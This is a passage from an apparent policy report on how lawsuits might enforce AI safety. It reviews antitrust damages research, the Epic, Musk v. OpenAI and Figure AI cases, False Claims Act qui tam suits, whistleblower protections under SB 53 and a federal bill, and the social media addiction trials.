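The main evidence comes from *Benefits From Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2008), in which law professors Robert Lande and Joshua Davis examined forty large private cases that had succeeded since 1990. Plaintiffs recovered between $18.0 billion and $19.6 billion in cash, while the Justice Department's criminal antitrust fines over the same period came to $4.2 billion. Lande and Davis also counted each year of a prison sentence as equal to a $5 million fine, which raised the department's total to about $6.4 billion. Fifteen of the forty cases, worth at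 least $7.6 billion, did not follow any government action.

In *Toward an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, Davis and Lande (2013) added twenty cases, which brought the total recovered in private suits to at least $33.8 billion. The Justice Department's total was $11.7 billion, even with each year of prison valued at $6 million. The totals would be equal only if a year in prison deterred companies as much as a loss of at least $40 million.

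Private plaintiffs took far more money from violators than prosecutors did, but usually less than the violators had overcharged. *Not Treble Damages* (Connor and Lande, 2015) compared what 71 cartels discovered since 1990 paid in private American suits with a neutral scholar's estimate of each cartel's overcharge, the extra amount its customers had paid. Only 14 cartels repaid the whole overcharge, and only seven of those repaid more than double.

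| How the suits began | Cartels | Median share of overcharge recovered | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a successful US government case | 36 | 52% | 81% |
| After a European ruling | 6 | 9% | 27% |
| Without either | 29 | 23% | 55% |
| All | 71 | 37% | 66% |

These averages overstate plaintiffs' overall recovery because they count a small cartel as heavily as a large one. Weighted by size, the recovery was 19%, or $19 million from a cartel that overcharged its customers by $100 million. Almost every case settles, and judges who review class settlements usually compare them with the actual loss rather than with tripled damages. The 19% figure is uncertain because 30 of the sales estimates were less reliable than the rest. Leaving those cartels out raises the weighted average to 31%. The calculation also omits criminal fines and any changes the companies had to make.

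According to the *2025 Antitrust Annual Report* (Davis and Clark, 2026), courts gave final approval to $6.7 billion in federal antitrust class action settlements in 2025, including $2.8 billion that the Blue Cross Blue Shield health insurers agreed to pay hospitals and doctors. Settlements approved since 2009 totaled $51.8 billion. Lawyers typically received 30% of a settlement, but 14% when it exceeded $1 billion. Cases took about 5.4 years on average to reach final approval.

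### Objections to the evidence

Davis and Lande chose their sixty cases because the suits had succeeded. Crane (2013), a law professor, objected in his presentation *A Skeptic's Take on Private Antitrust Enforcement* that such a sample cannot show whether private cases generally have merit. He cited court statistics showing that judges dismissed 75% of private antitrust cases before trial, against the plaintiffs' wishes. He also argued that defendants may pay $50 million to settle a weak claim. If a plaintiff has a 10% chance of proving a $500 million loss, the defendant's expected cost after damages are tripled is $150 million, even before legal fees.

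Davis and Lande had already conceded that their sample was not representative. That flaw does not affect the comparison with the Justice Department, because adding unsuccessful suits would not reduce what the successful ones recovered. In reply to doubts about the suits' merit, they noted that 53 of the 60 cases had some outside sign of it, such as a criminal conviction, a government settlement or a ruling for the plaintiffs before trial. Some of these signs are weak, such as surviving a motion to dismiss. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, funded the research.

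Crane's objection that suits take too long is harder to answer. In one case in the first study, the conduct began in 1990 and the litigation ended in 2003, while chief executives stayed in their jobs for five and a half years on average. A manager deciding whether to rush a product to market may reasonably expect to be gone before the company pays damages. This weakens deterrence in any field where suits are slow, including AI.

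The record also contains more evidence about cartels than about misconduct by one company. Of the 1,498 class settlements that Davis and Clark counted, only 31 rested solely on the law against monopolisation, which a company can break by itself. A developer that neglects safety usually acts alone, without co-conspirators who might confess, so private suits would probably work less well against developers than they have against cartels.

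### How suing became more expensive

Crane also argued that judges who worry about treble damages respond by narrowing antitrust law, which weakens government cases too. Supreme Court rulings have made private suits harder to bring, including as class actions.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but the consumers had no direct evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court ended the case before discovery, holding that a complaint needs enough facts to make the claim plausible and that similar behaviour alone does not suggest a conspiracy. The majority worried that the expense of discovery pushes defendants to settle weak cases, but plaintiffs usually need discovery to find proof of a secret agreement.

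The Court extended the rule to all federal civil suits in 2009, so it would also apply to a plaintiff who suspects a developer of skipping safety tests but has not seen its records. Defendants won 158 antitrust class actions between 2009 and 2025, and Davis and Clark found that 106 of those wins came at this early stage.

*Comcast v. Behrend* (2013) raised the cost of forming a class. More than two million cable subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of gaining control of the region by buying and swapping local systems. They offered four explanations of how this had raised prices, and the trial judge accepted one. Their expert estimated damages of about $876 million, using a model that combined the effects of all four. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the class could not rely on a model that did not isolate the accepted explanation. Plaintiffs now have to pay for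 detailed economic work before they know whether they will have a class. The Comcast customers later settled for $50 million, with a smaller class.

In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), an Oakland restaurant and other merchants said that American Express had used its power over charge cards to make them accept its credit cards at fees about 30% higher than competitors charged. Their contracts required individual arbitration. An economist testified that the study needed to prove the claim would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and might cost more than $1 million. The most a single merchant could recover was $12,850, or $38,549 when tripled.

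Even if victory had been certain, covering a $1 million expert report would have taken the recoveries from 26 merchants' claims. A lawyer working for 40% of the recovery with a 30% chance of winning would have needed 217 merchants. The contract barred merchants from joining their claims, and Justice Elena Kagan noted in dissent that it also barred them from sharing an expert report or recovering its cost from American Express. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that the law guarantees the right to pursue a claim, even if the claim isn't worth pursuing.

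The ruling still matters to antitrust lawyers, and the American Antitrust Institute's *Class Action Issues Update Spring 2026* (2026) begins its discussion with mandatory arbitration. Plaintiffs' lawyers have partly overcome arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual claims at once, so that the company owes an arbitration fee on each. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after facing more than 75,000 claims, mostly over its Alexa voice assistant. The tactic works for simple claims that lawyers can copy, but it would not pay for an expensive study of how one AI model behaves.

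### Epic Games against Apple and Google

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, did not need a contingency-fee lawyer or a class action to sue Apple and Google. In August 2020 it added its own payment system to the phone versions of the game to avoid the companies' commissions of up to 30%. Both companies removed *Fortnite* from their app stores that day, and Epic sued them in federal court in California. It sought changes to their rules but no damages.

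Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried the Apple case without a jury in 2021 and rejected all of Epic's federal antitrust claims. She also ordered Epic to pay Apple millions of dollars for breaking its contract. Epic won only under California's unfair competition law, which might also let private plaintiffs sue over breaches of SB 53. On that claim, she ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying.

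The order took full effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple then began charging a 27% commission on purchases made through the new links, which left developers little reason to use them. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order, banned any commission on those purchases and asked prosecutors to consider a criminal case. *Fortnite* returned to American iPhones the next month. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that Apple could charge some commission.

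The Google case went better for Epic. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly. Google had let employees' chat messages auto-delete when it had a duty to keep them, and Judge James Donato told jurors they could assume the missing messages would have hurt its case. In October 2024 he ordered Google to carry rival app stores for three years, give them access to its catalogue of apps, and stop forcing developers to use its payment system. The appeals court upheld the order in July 2025.

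Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, said in 2025 that the company had spent more than $100 million on lawyers. Apple also asked the court to make Epic pay $73 million of Apple's legal costs. Few plaintiffs could take on such a risk for a suit that offered no damages. Epic needed almost five years and a contempt ruling to change Apple's conduct in practice, and a plaintiff without Epic's money would probably have stopped after the 2021 judgment or accepted the 27% fee.

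### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is the closest anyone has come to enforcing an AI developer's founding commitments in court. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity, and he gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which later raised billions of dollars from Microsoft.

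Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. The federal case went to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had also heard Epic's case against Apple. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, but offered an early trial on the central claims and left others, including antitrust claims, for later.

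The most important claim was breach of charitable trust, which alleged that OpenAI had accepted donations for a public purpose and then used them for private gain. In most states an attorney general enforces such promises, and a donor often has no standing to do so. California's attorney general declined to join Musk, saying Musk had not shown how the suit would serve the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless sent the case to trial in January 2026. Musk then dropped his fraud claims, so the jury considered breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit), and a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach.

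The trial began in Oakland in late April. Musk wanted the court to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and undo the company's restructuring. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the money at stake at $150 billion, which Musk said should go to OpenAI's non-profit. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it immediately. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the deadline for suing, neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

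Discovery made public many of the founders' emails and parts of the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The suit may also have pressured the company, which announced in May 2025 that its non-profit would keep control. But OpenAI attributed that decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general obtained conditions on the restructuring in October 2025, without a trial. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the new company's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release. No private plaintiff has won anything comparable from an AI developer.

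### Whether rivals protect the public

Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, when he sued. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit, which made it easy for OpenAI to describe the suit as an attempt to slow it down. Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI over purely commercial matters. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). While Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its duty to humanity, xAI was asking courts to strike down AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota.

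A rival that sues for selfish reasons can still expose a real breach, and it has the money and technical staff to understand one. In the forty cases that Lande and Davis studied, competitors recovered at least $4 billion in six suits. Microsoft was the defendant in five of the six, and four of those five followed the government's own monopoly case against it.

Problems tend to arise when the rival settles. Netscape, the browser company that Microsoft had defeated, belonged to AOL Time Warner when it sued. AOL settled in 2003 for $750 million and a free seven-year licence to distribute Microsoft's own browser. In November 2025, Epic and Google asked Judge Donato to replace his order with terms they had negotiated. At a hearing in January 2026, he disclosed that Epic had also agreed to spend about $800 million on Google's services over six years, and he questioned whether the partnership had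 softened Epic's demands. An AI developer that sued over a competitor's safety failures could likewise drop the claim in exchange for computing power or a licence, and the public would have no say unless a judge had to approve the deal.

Rivals also have no reason to sue over a practice they share. If every frontier developer cut its testing time to keep up with the others, any that sued would risk a countersuit. Rivals' interests come closest to the public's when a careful developer loses customers to one that falsely claims to be careful.

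The Lanham Act, a federal law, already lets companies, but not consumers, sue over a competitor's false advertising. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), a pomegranate juice maker sued over a Coca-Cola product labelled "pomegranate blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. Private people cannot enforce the federal food labelling law, and Coca-Cola argued that this ruled out the suit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because competitors understand the market in ways that regulators may not.

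Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, but a developer could use the same argument against a competitor that advertised safety tests it had never run. The developer would have to show that the false claim appeared in commercial advertising, mattered to customers and cost it business. That would be easier with a sales brochure for corporate clients than with a safety framework. POM lost its own case before a jury in 2016.

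## Whistleblower suits

Employees who run an AI developer's safety tests know what happens inside the company, while rivals usually have to guess. American law offers those employees two kinds of suit. In a retaliation suit, an employee seeks compensation because her employer punished her for reporting a problem. The court has to decide why the employer punished her, not whether the product was dangerous. In a qui tam suit, she sues over the wrongdoing itself in the government's name and receives a share of any money the government recovers.

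### How a False Claims Act suit works

Most qui tam suits rely on the False Claims Act. Congress passed it in 1863 to punish suppliers who were defrauding the Union army, and strengthened it in 1986. It covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment from the federal government or causes someone else to make one. A liable defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of between about $14,300 and $28,600 for each false claim.

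The person who brings the suit, called the relator, files her complaint under seal, hidden from the defendant and the public, and gives the government her evidence. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate. Judges can extend the deadline, and many complaints stay secret for years. If the department joins the case, it takes the lead and the relator usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, she may continue alone and receives 25% to 30%. A losing defendant also pays her lawyers.

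A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf avoids several obstacles that stop other private plaintiffs. She needs no injury of her own, because she sues over the government's injury. Unlike the telephone customers in *Twombly*, she often has the incriminating documents before she files. An arbitration clause may not stop her either, since a federal appeals court held in 2017 that an employee's arbitration agreement did not cover her qui tam claims.

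Even after declining to join a whistleblower's suit, the Justice Department can enter it later for good cause and ask the judge to dismiss it over the whistleblower's objection. The Supreme Court confirmed this power in 2023. Willett (2026) explained for the Fifth Circuit in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the whistleblower's claims still belong to the government.

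### Results with and without the government

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 30, 2025, up from the previous record of 980 the year before. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion-plus in False Claims Act settlements and judgments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

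Insiders may not account for most of the growth in filings. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, reports that the department seems to attribute the growth to "data miners" who use AI to search public data for fraud. Of the 317 additional cases, 221 were outside health care and defence. Only 41 suits were in defence, the category that would include many sales of AI models to the government.

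The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* separate the cases that the government joined or otherwise pursued from those it declined:

| | Government joined | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments, fiscal year 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Paid to relators, fiscal year 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |
| Settlements and judgments since October 1986 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
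| Paid to relators since October 1986 | $8.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

The 2025 figures greatly overstate how successful relators usually are when they continue alone. As TAF Coalition points out, the total for declined cases includes judgments of $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and $290 million against CVS Caremark, both of which were still on appeal. Without them, declined cases brought in about $0.4 billion, roughly a tenth of the remaining qui tam total. Since 1986, their share has been 13%.

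The department joins perhaps a quarter of qui tam suits. If it had joined exactly a quarter of the 18,253 filed since 1986, the average joined suit would have brought in about $11.6 million and the average declined suit about $0.6 million. Government lawyers, investigators and subpoenas explain some of that difference, but some of it arises because the department tends to join the strongest cases.

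The Janssen case shows that relators can win a large judgment without the government's help, but that the government can still challenge it on appeal. Two former sales representatives sued in 2012 over the marketing of HIV drugs, and the government declined to join. They won at trial in 2024. The judgment was about $360 million in tripled damages and $1.28 billion in penalties on nearly 160,000 claims. In August 2025 the Justice Department told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several errors and that the case needed a fresh look, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. The appeals court heard the case in March 2026 and then appointed a mediator. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reported in October that the case was still pending.

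### The constitutional challenge in *Zafirov*

Janssen also argues that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. A federal judge in Florida accepted that argument in another case in 2024. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to increase its payments. The government declined to join. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle held that qui tam plaintiffs exercise so much federal power that they are "officers of the United States", whom the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint. She dismissed the suit because Zafirov had not been appointed in any of these ways.

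The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. An officer must hold a continuing position, and the court found that a relator does not. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) lists the reasons: her role ends with her case, she receives a single payment rather than a salary, and nobody can succeed her.

The court sent two other arguments back to Mizelle. The defendants say that the Act gives private people executive power that belongs to the president, and that the president has too little control over relators to ensure that they carry out the law faithfully. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the Court should consider the question in an appropriate case, according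 to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Every federal appeals court that has ruled on the issue has upheld the suits.

Relators are in some ways more vulnerable to this challenge than the NAACP is in its suit against xAI, because they sue over harm to the government rather than to themselves. But the government can ask a court to dismiss a qui tam suit, so the president keeps more control over it. Congress has also passed qui tam laws since the 1790s, and the Justice Department defends the current one.

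If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the government could still sue under the False Claims Act. Employees could still report fraud, but they could no longer pursue a case the government declined to take. State false claims laws would probably survive. California's lets private people sue over fraud against state and local governments, so it could cover fraud in the sale of a model to a California agency.

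### A misstated safety test

Suppose a federal health agency pays a developer $20 million for a year's use of a model, in twelve monthly instalments. The contract requires the developer to certify that it has completed every test in its published safety framework. The developer certifies this, even though it skipped half of the tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. A safety engineer who worked on the tests files a qui tam suit.

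The whistleblower first has to prove that the certification was false. That is easy if the framework lists the tests and the records show that some never took place, though the developer could argue that it had replaced them with equivalent ones. A promise of "rigorous evaluation" would be much harder to prove false. She must also connect the falsehood to the government's payment. A misleading blog post would not be enough unless it helped to win the contract. Judges require detailed allegations of fraud, which could be a problem for an engineer who has never seen the contract or the invoices.

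The whistleblower must also prove knowledge, which under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that this depends on what the defendant itself believed. The developer might say that its sales staff signed the certification in good faith. SB 53 could weaken that defence, because it requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report violations internally and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the engineer had used that channel, the company's leaders would have difficulty claiming ignorance.

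The engineer's hardest task would probably be proving that the lie was material, meaning that it could have affected the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If the government pays a claim knowing that the supplier broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that likes the model may keep using it after the engineer comes forward, and the developer would cite that against her. Her case would be stronger if the contract made the tests a condition of payment, or if the agency had rejected other suppliers that skipped them.

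The engineer would not have to show that the model had harmed anyone, but her reward would depend on how a court measured the government's loss. The loss would be the full price if the skipped tests made the model worthless to the agency, or $2 million if the agency would have paid that much less for a half-tested model. The table covers a case in which the government declines to join and the judge imposes the maximum penalty on each of the twelve invoices.

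| Government's loss | Tripled | Penalties | Total | Relator's share (25–30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $60 million | $0.3 million | $60.3 million | $15.1–18.1 million |
| $2 million | $6 million | $0.3 million | $6.3 million | $1.6–1.9 million |

A lawyer who takes 40% of the relator's share and has a 30% chance of winning could expect about $2 million in the first case and $0.2 million in the second, not counting any fees the defendant pays. The second case would be worth bringing only if the government did most of the work. In either case, the developer would owe more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

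Cybersecurity cases show that the theory can work for technical promises. In July 2025 Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing machines with insecure software and misrepresented their security. The government said the claims were false whether or not any breach had occurred. The former Illumina manager who brought the suit received $1.9 million. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 after its former head of cybersecurity accused it of overstating its compliance with federal rules. The government had declined to join that case, and the company settled on the second day of trial.

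Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine is a less encouraging precedent. Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor running three of the vaccine's trial sites. She told her supervisors, and then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about departures from the trial's rules. Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the FDA. In her qui tam suit, she alleged that the FDA would not have authorised the vaccine, and the government would not have bought it, if officials had known about the misconduct.

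The government first declined to join the case, then entered it to end it. It said that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that the litigation would burden federal agencies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026. This does not show that her allegations were right, but the government could also enter a relator's strong AI case to try to end it, as it did when the NAACP sued xAI over its turbines.

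### The SEC's award programme and OpenAI's exit agreements

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, also pays insiders, but it does not let them sue on its behalf. Under a 2010 law, a person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip, and she does not have to fund a lawsuit. The SEC has awarded more than $2 billion, including about $279 million to one person in 2023. But if the SEC ignores a tip, the whistleblower receives no award.

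The programme covers lies to investors, including investors in private companies, so it could apply to a developer that exaggerated its safety work while raising money, even if it sold nothing to the government. The tip would have to describe a violation of securities law, so evidence that a model is unsafe would not be enough by itself.

SEC rules also prohibit companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid a $225,000 penalty because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

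A dispute over similar terms at OpenAI began in May 2024, when Vox reported that the company had told departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Bad publicity led the company to release former employees from the promise not to criticise it in less than two weeks, without a lawsuit.

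That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made employees waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so such a complaint may have no visible result for years.

### SB 53's protections for employees

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making contracts that stop "covered employees" from reporting safety problems, and from punishing those who do. The text published by the California Legislature defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes most of a developer's engineers, as well as independent contractors and the staff of outside testing organisations.

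A covered employee may report either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, and needs only reasonable cause to believe it. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The clause does not protect a report to a journalist. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them when they report suspected lawbreaking to a public agency, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

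Suppose a covered employee tells the attorney general that her company skipped a promised test, and the company dismisses her three weeks later in a reorganisation. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal, and it holds the documents that would reveal the real one.

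An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 can ask for a temporary order as soon as she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order, so she could be back at work while the case continues. If she wins, the judge may make the company pay her lawyers. SB 53 sets no fixed damages for retaliation, but she can claim the remedies available under other state laws.

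None of this gives the employee a share of any penalty that results from her report. If the attorney general does nothing, the employee cannot enforce the safety duty herself. The public may not learn what she reported, because employee reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports without names.

### Robert Gruendel's suit against Figure AI

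The best-known suit by an AI safety employee concerns robots rather than language models. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that makes humanoid robots, sued it in federal court on November 21, 2025. He claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he warned them that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before he sued (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

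Gruendel says that a July review praised his "continued growth and impact", and that Figure attributed his dismissal to a change in business direction. Figure told reporters that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The review would help him, because it is hard to reconcile with a firing for poor performance. His complaint also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. If true, that could interest the SEC.

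Gruendel's suit rests on general claims of whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination. SB 53 would probably not have helped him even if it had been in force when Figure fired him. A robot that injures one person is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, and Figure may not have trained a model large enough to count as a frontier developer. If he wins, the court can award him compensation, but it would not ordinarily order Figure to redesign the robot. The suit can still affect safety indirectly, because the complaint is public and discovery may produce internal test results.

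### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a House version. The act had not become law by August 3, 2026, when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI statute, on non-consensual intimate images.

The Senate bill would protect many more people than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The bill would protect reports to members of Congress, among others, but not to journalists.

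A worker would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court, with a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and her lawyers' fees. No contract could waive these rights, and her employer could not force her into arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but object that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response to a danger, however superficial. The bill also doesn't cover reports that a developer broke a state law, such as SB 53, and may not cover researchers at independent testing organisations. Narrow definitions also weakened the protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many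 because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

Equity could matter even more to employees of frontier developers. Suppose a researcher has a salary of $400,000 and $3 million in unvested equity. If her employer fires her and she is out of work for a year, she loses $3.4 million. Double back pay would give her $800,000. She might not recover the equity, because courts disagree about unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity explicitly and to add a penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For OpenAI, the maximum would have been about $130 million in 2025.

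The Great American AI Act draft includes a version of the House bill. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, report that this version protects only reports about violations of federal law or regulations related to AI. It would therefore protect an employee who reported a breach of the draft's own safety duties, but not one who warned about a new danger that no federal rule covered. If the draft's ban on state AI development laws also displaced SB 53's employee protections, which is debatable, the second employee could lose her protection under California law.

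## The social media addiction trials

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and the SEC internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. State attorneys general opened a nationwide investigation later that year. In 2022 families began suing Facebook's parent company, Meta, along with Snap, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube. Private plaintiffs and states have since pursued these companies over largely the same conduct, partly before the same judge, so the results of the private and state cases can be compared.

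### How thousands of suits reached two judges

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court took the suits filed in California's state courts. A federal panel sent suits from federal courts around the country to Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, also the judge in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Each proceeding had more than 3,000 cases by November (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The federal group also includes school districts, which want the companies to pay for the extra counselling and crisis management they say their students now need.

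Neither judge combined the injured users into a class. In coordinated proceedings like these, the judge usually appoints a committee of plaintiffs' lawyers to run discovery and hire experts. The committee members' firms pay these costs up front. To repay them, the judge usually orders a small percentage held back from every later settlement, including those won by firms outside the committee.

Suppose the work common to all the cases cost $100 million. A lawyer who takes 40% of any recovery and has a 30% chance of winning would need a single client with $833 million in damages to break even. With 3,000 clients, the cost falls to about $33,000 each, and damages of $280,000 per client would be enough. The companies' arbitration defence is also weaker than usual, because most of the plaintiffs signed up as children and minors can generally cancel their contracts.

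### Suing over design instead of posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A girl who sued Instagram over posts in her feed that praised self-starvation would probably lose for that reason.

Parents got around the law in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) by arguing that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged dangerous driving. Their sons had died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. A federal appeals court let the suit continue because Snap had designed the filter itself and could have made it safer without changing anything a user had posted.

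The addiction suits apply the same reasoning to features such as endless feeds, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Families suing over chatbots have since used this reasoning too. In October 2023 Kuhl let the users' negligence claims go ahead but rejected their claims under the stricter rules for defective products, because she did not consider the apps products in that sense.

The following month, Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls and filters that alter a user's appearance. But she ruled that Section 230 protected the companies' recommendation algorithms, endless feeds, and failure to set default time limits or block the apps at night. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned users about those features.

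Meta tried to appeal on Section 230 grounds before trial, but the appeals court ruled that it did not yet have jurisdiction, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The cases therefore reached juries before any higher court had decided whether the design theory covers addictive features. In a panel discussion published in Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026), the law professor Matthew Lawrence pointed out that the Supreme Court has never approved the theory and could still give Meta a complete victory.

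### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was Kaley, a woman from Chico, California, whom the court also identified by her initials, K.G.M. She said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use caused depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance. Snap settled with her on January 20, 2026. TikTok settled a week later, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026).

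The evidence against Meta came largely from its own files. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes a document that advised the company to "bring them in as tweens" if it wanted to succeed with teenagers. Another document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Kuhl also made Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testify in person.

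The companies answered that Kaley's medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her illness. This was potentially a strong defence, but the jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not whether the apps were the only cause.

After five weeks of testimony, the jury decided on March 25 that it was. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Meta's 70% share came to $4.2 million and Google's to $1.8 million.

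Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, or roughly $382,000 a minute, so its share of the award equalled 11 minutes of revenue. The verdict didn't require either company to change its apps. A 40% fee, or $2.4 million, would not have paid for much of the work behind the case. The trial was valuable to the lawyers mainly because of their other clients. If 3,000 plaintiffs won the same award and jurors divided it the same way, Meta would owe $12.6 billion. Many of those plaintiffs surely have weaker cases, but the verdict made a reduced version of that sum a realistic threat.

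In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July. During the trial, their lawyers had repeatedly questioned whether the evidence strayed into matters that Section 230 protects (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026). A reversal on that ground would damage thousands of other claims.

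### Settling before the jury hears the evidence

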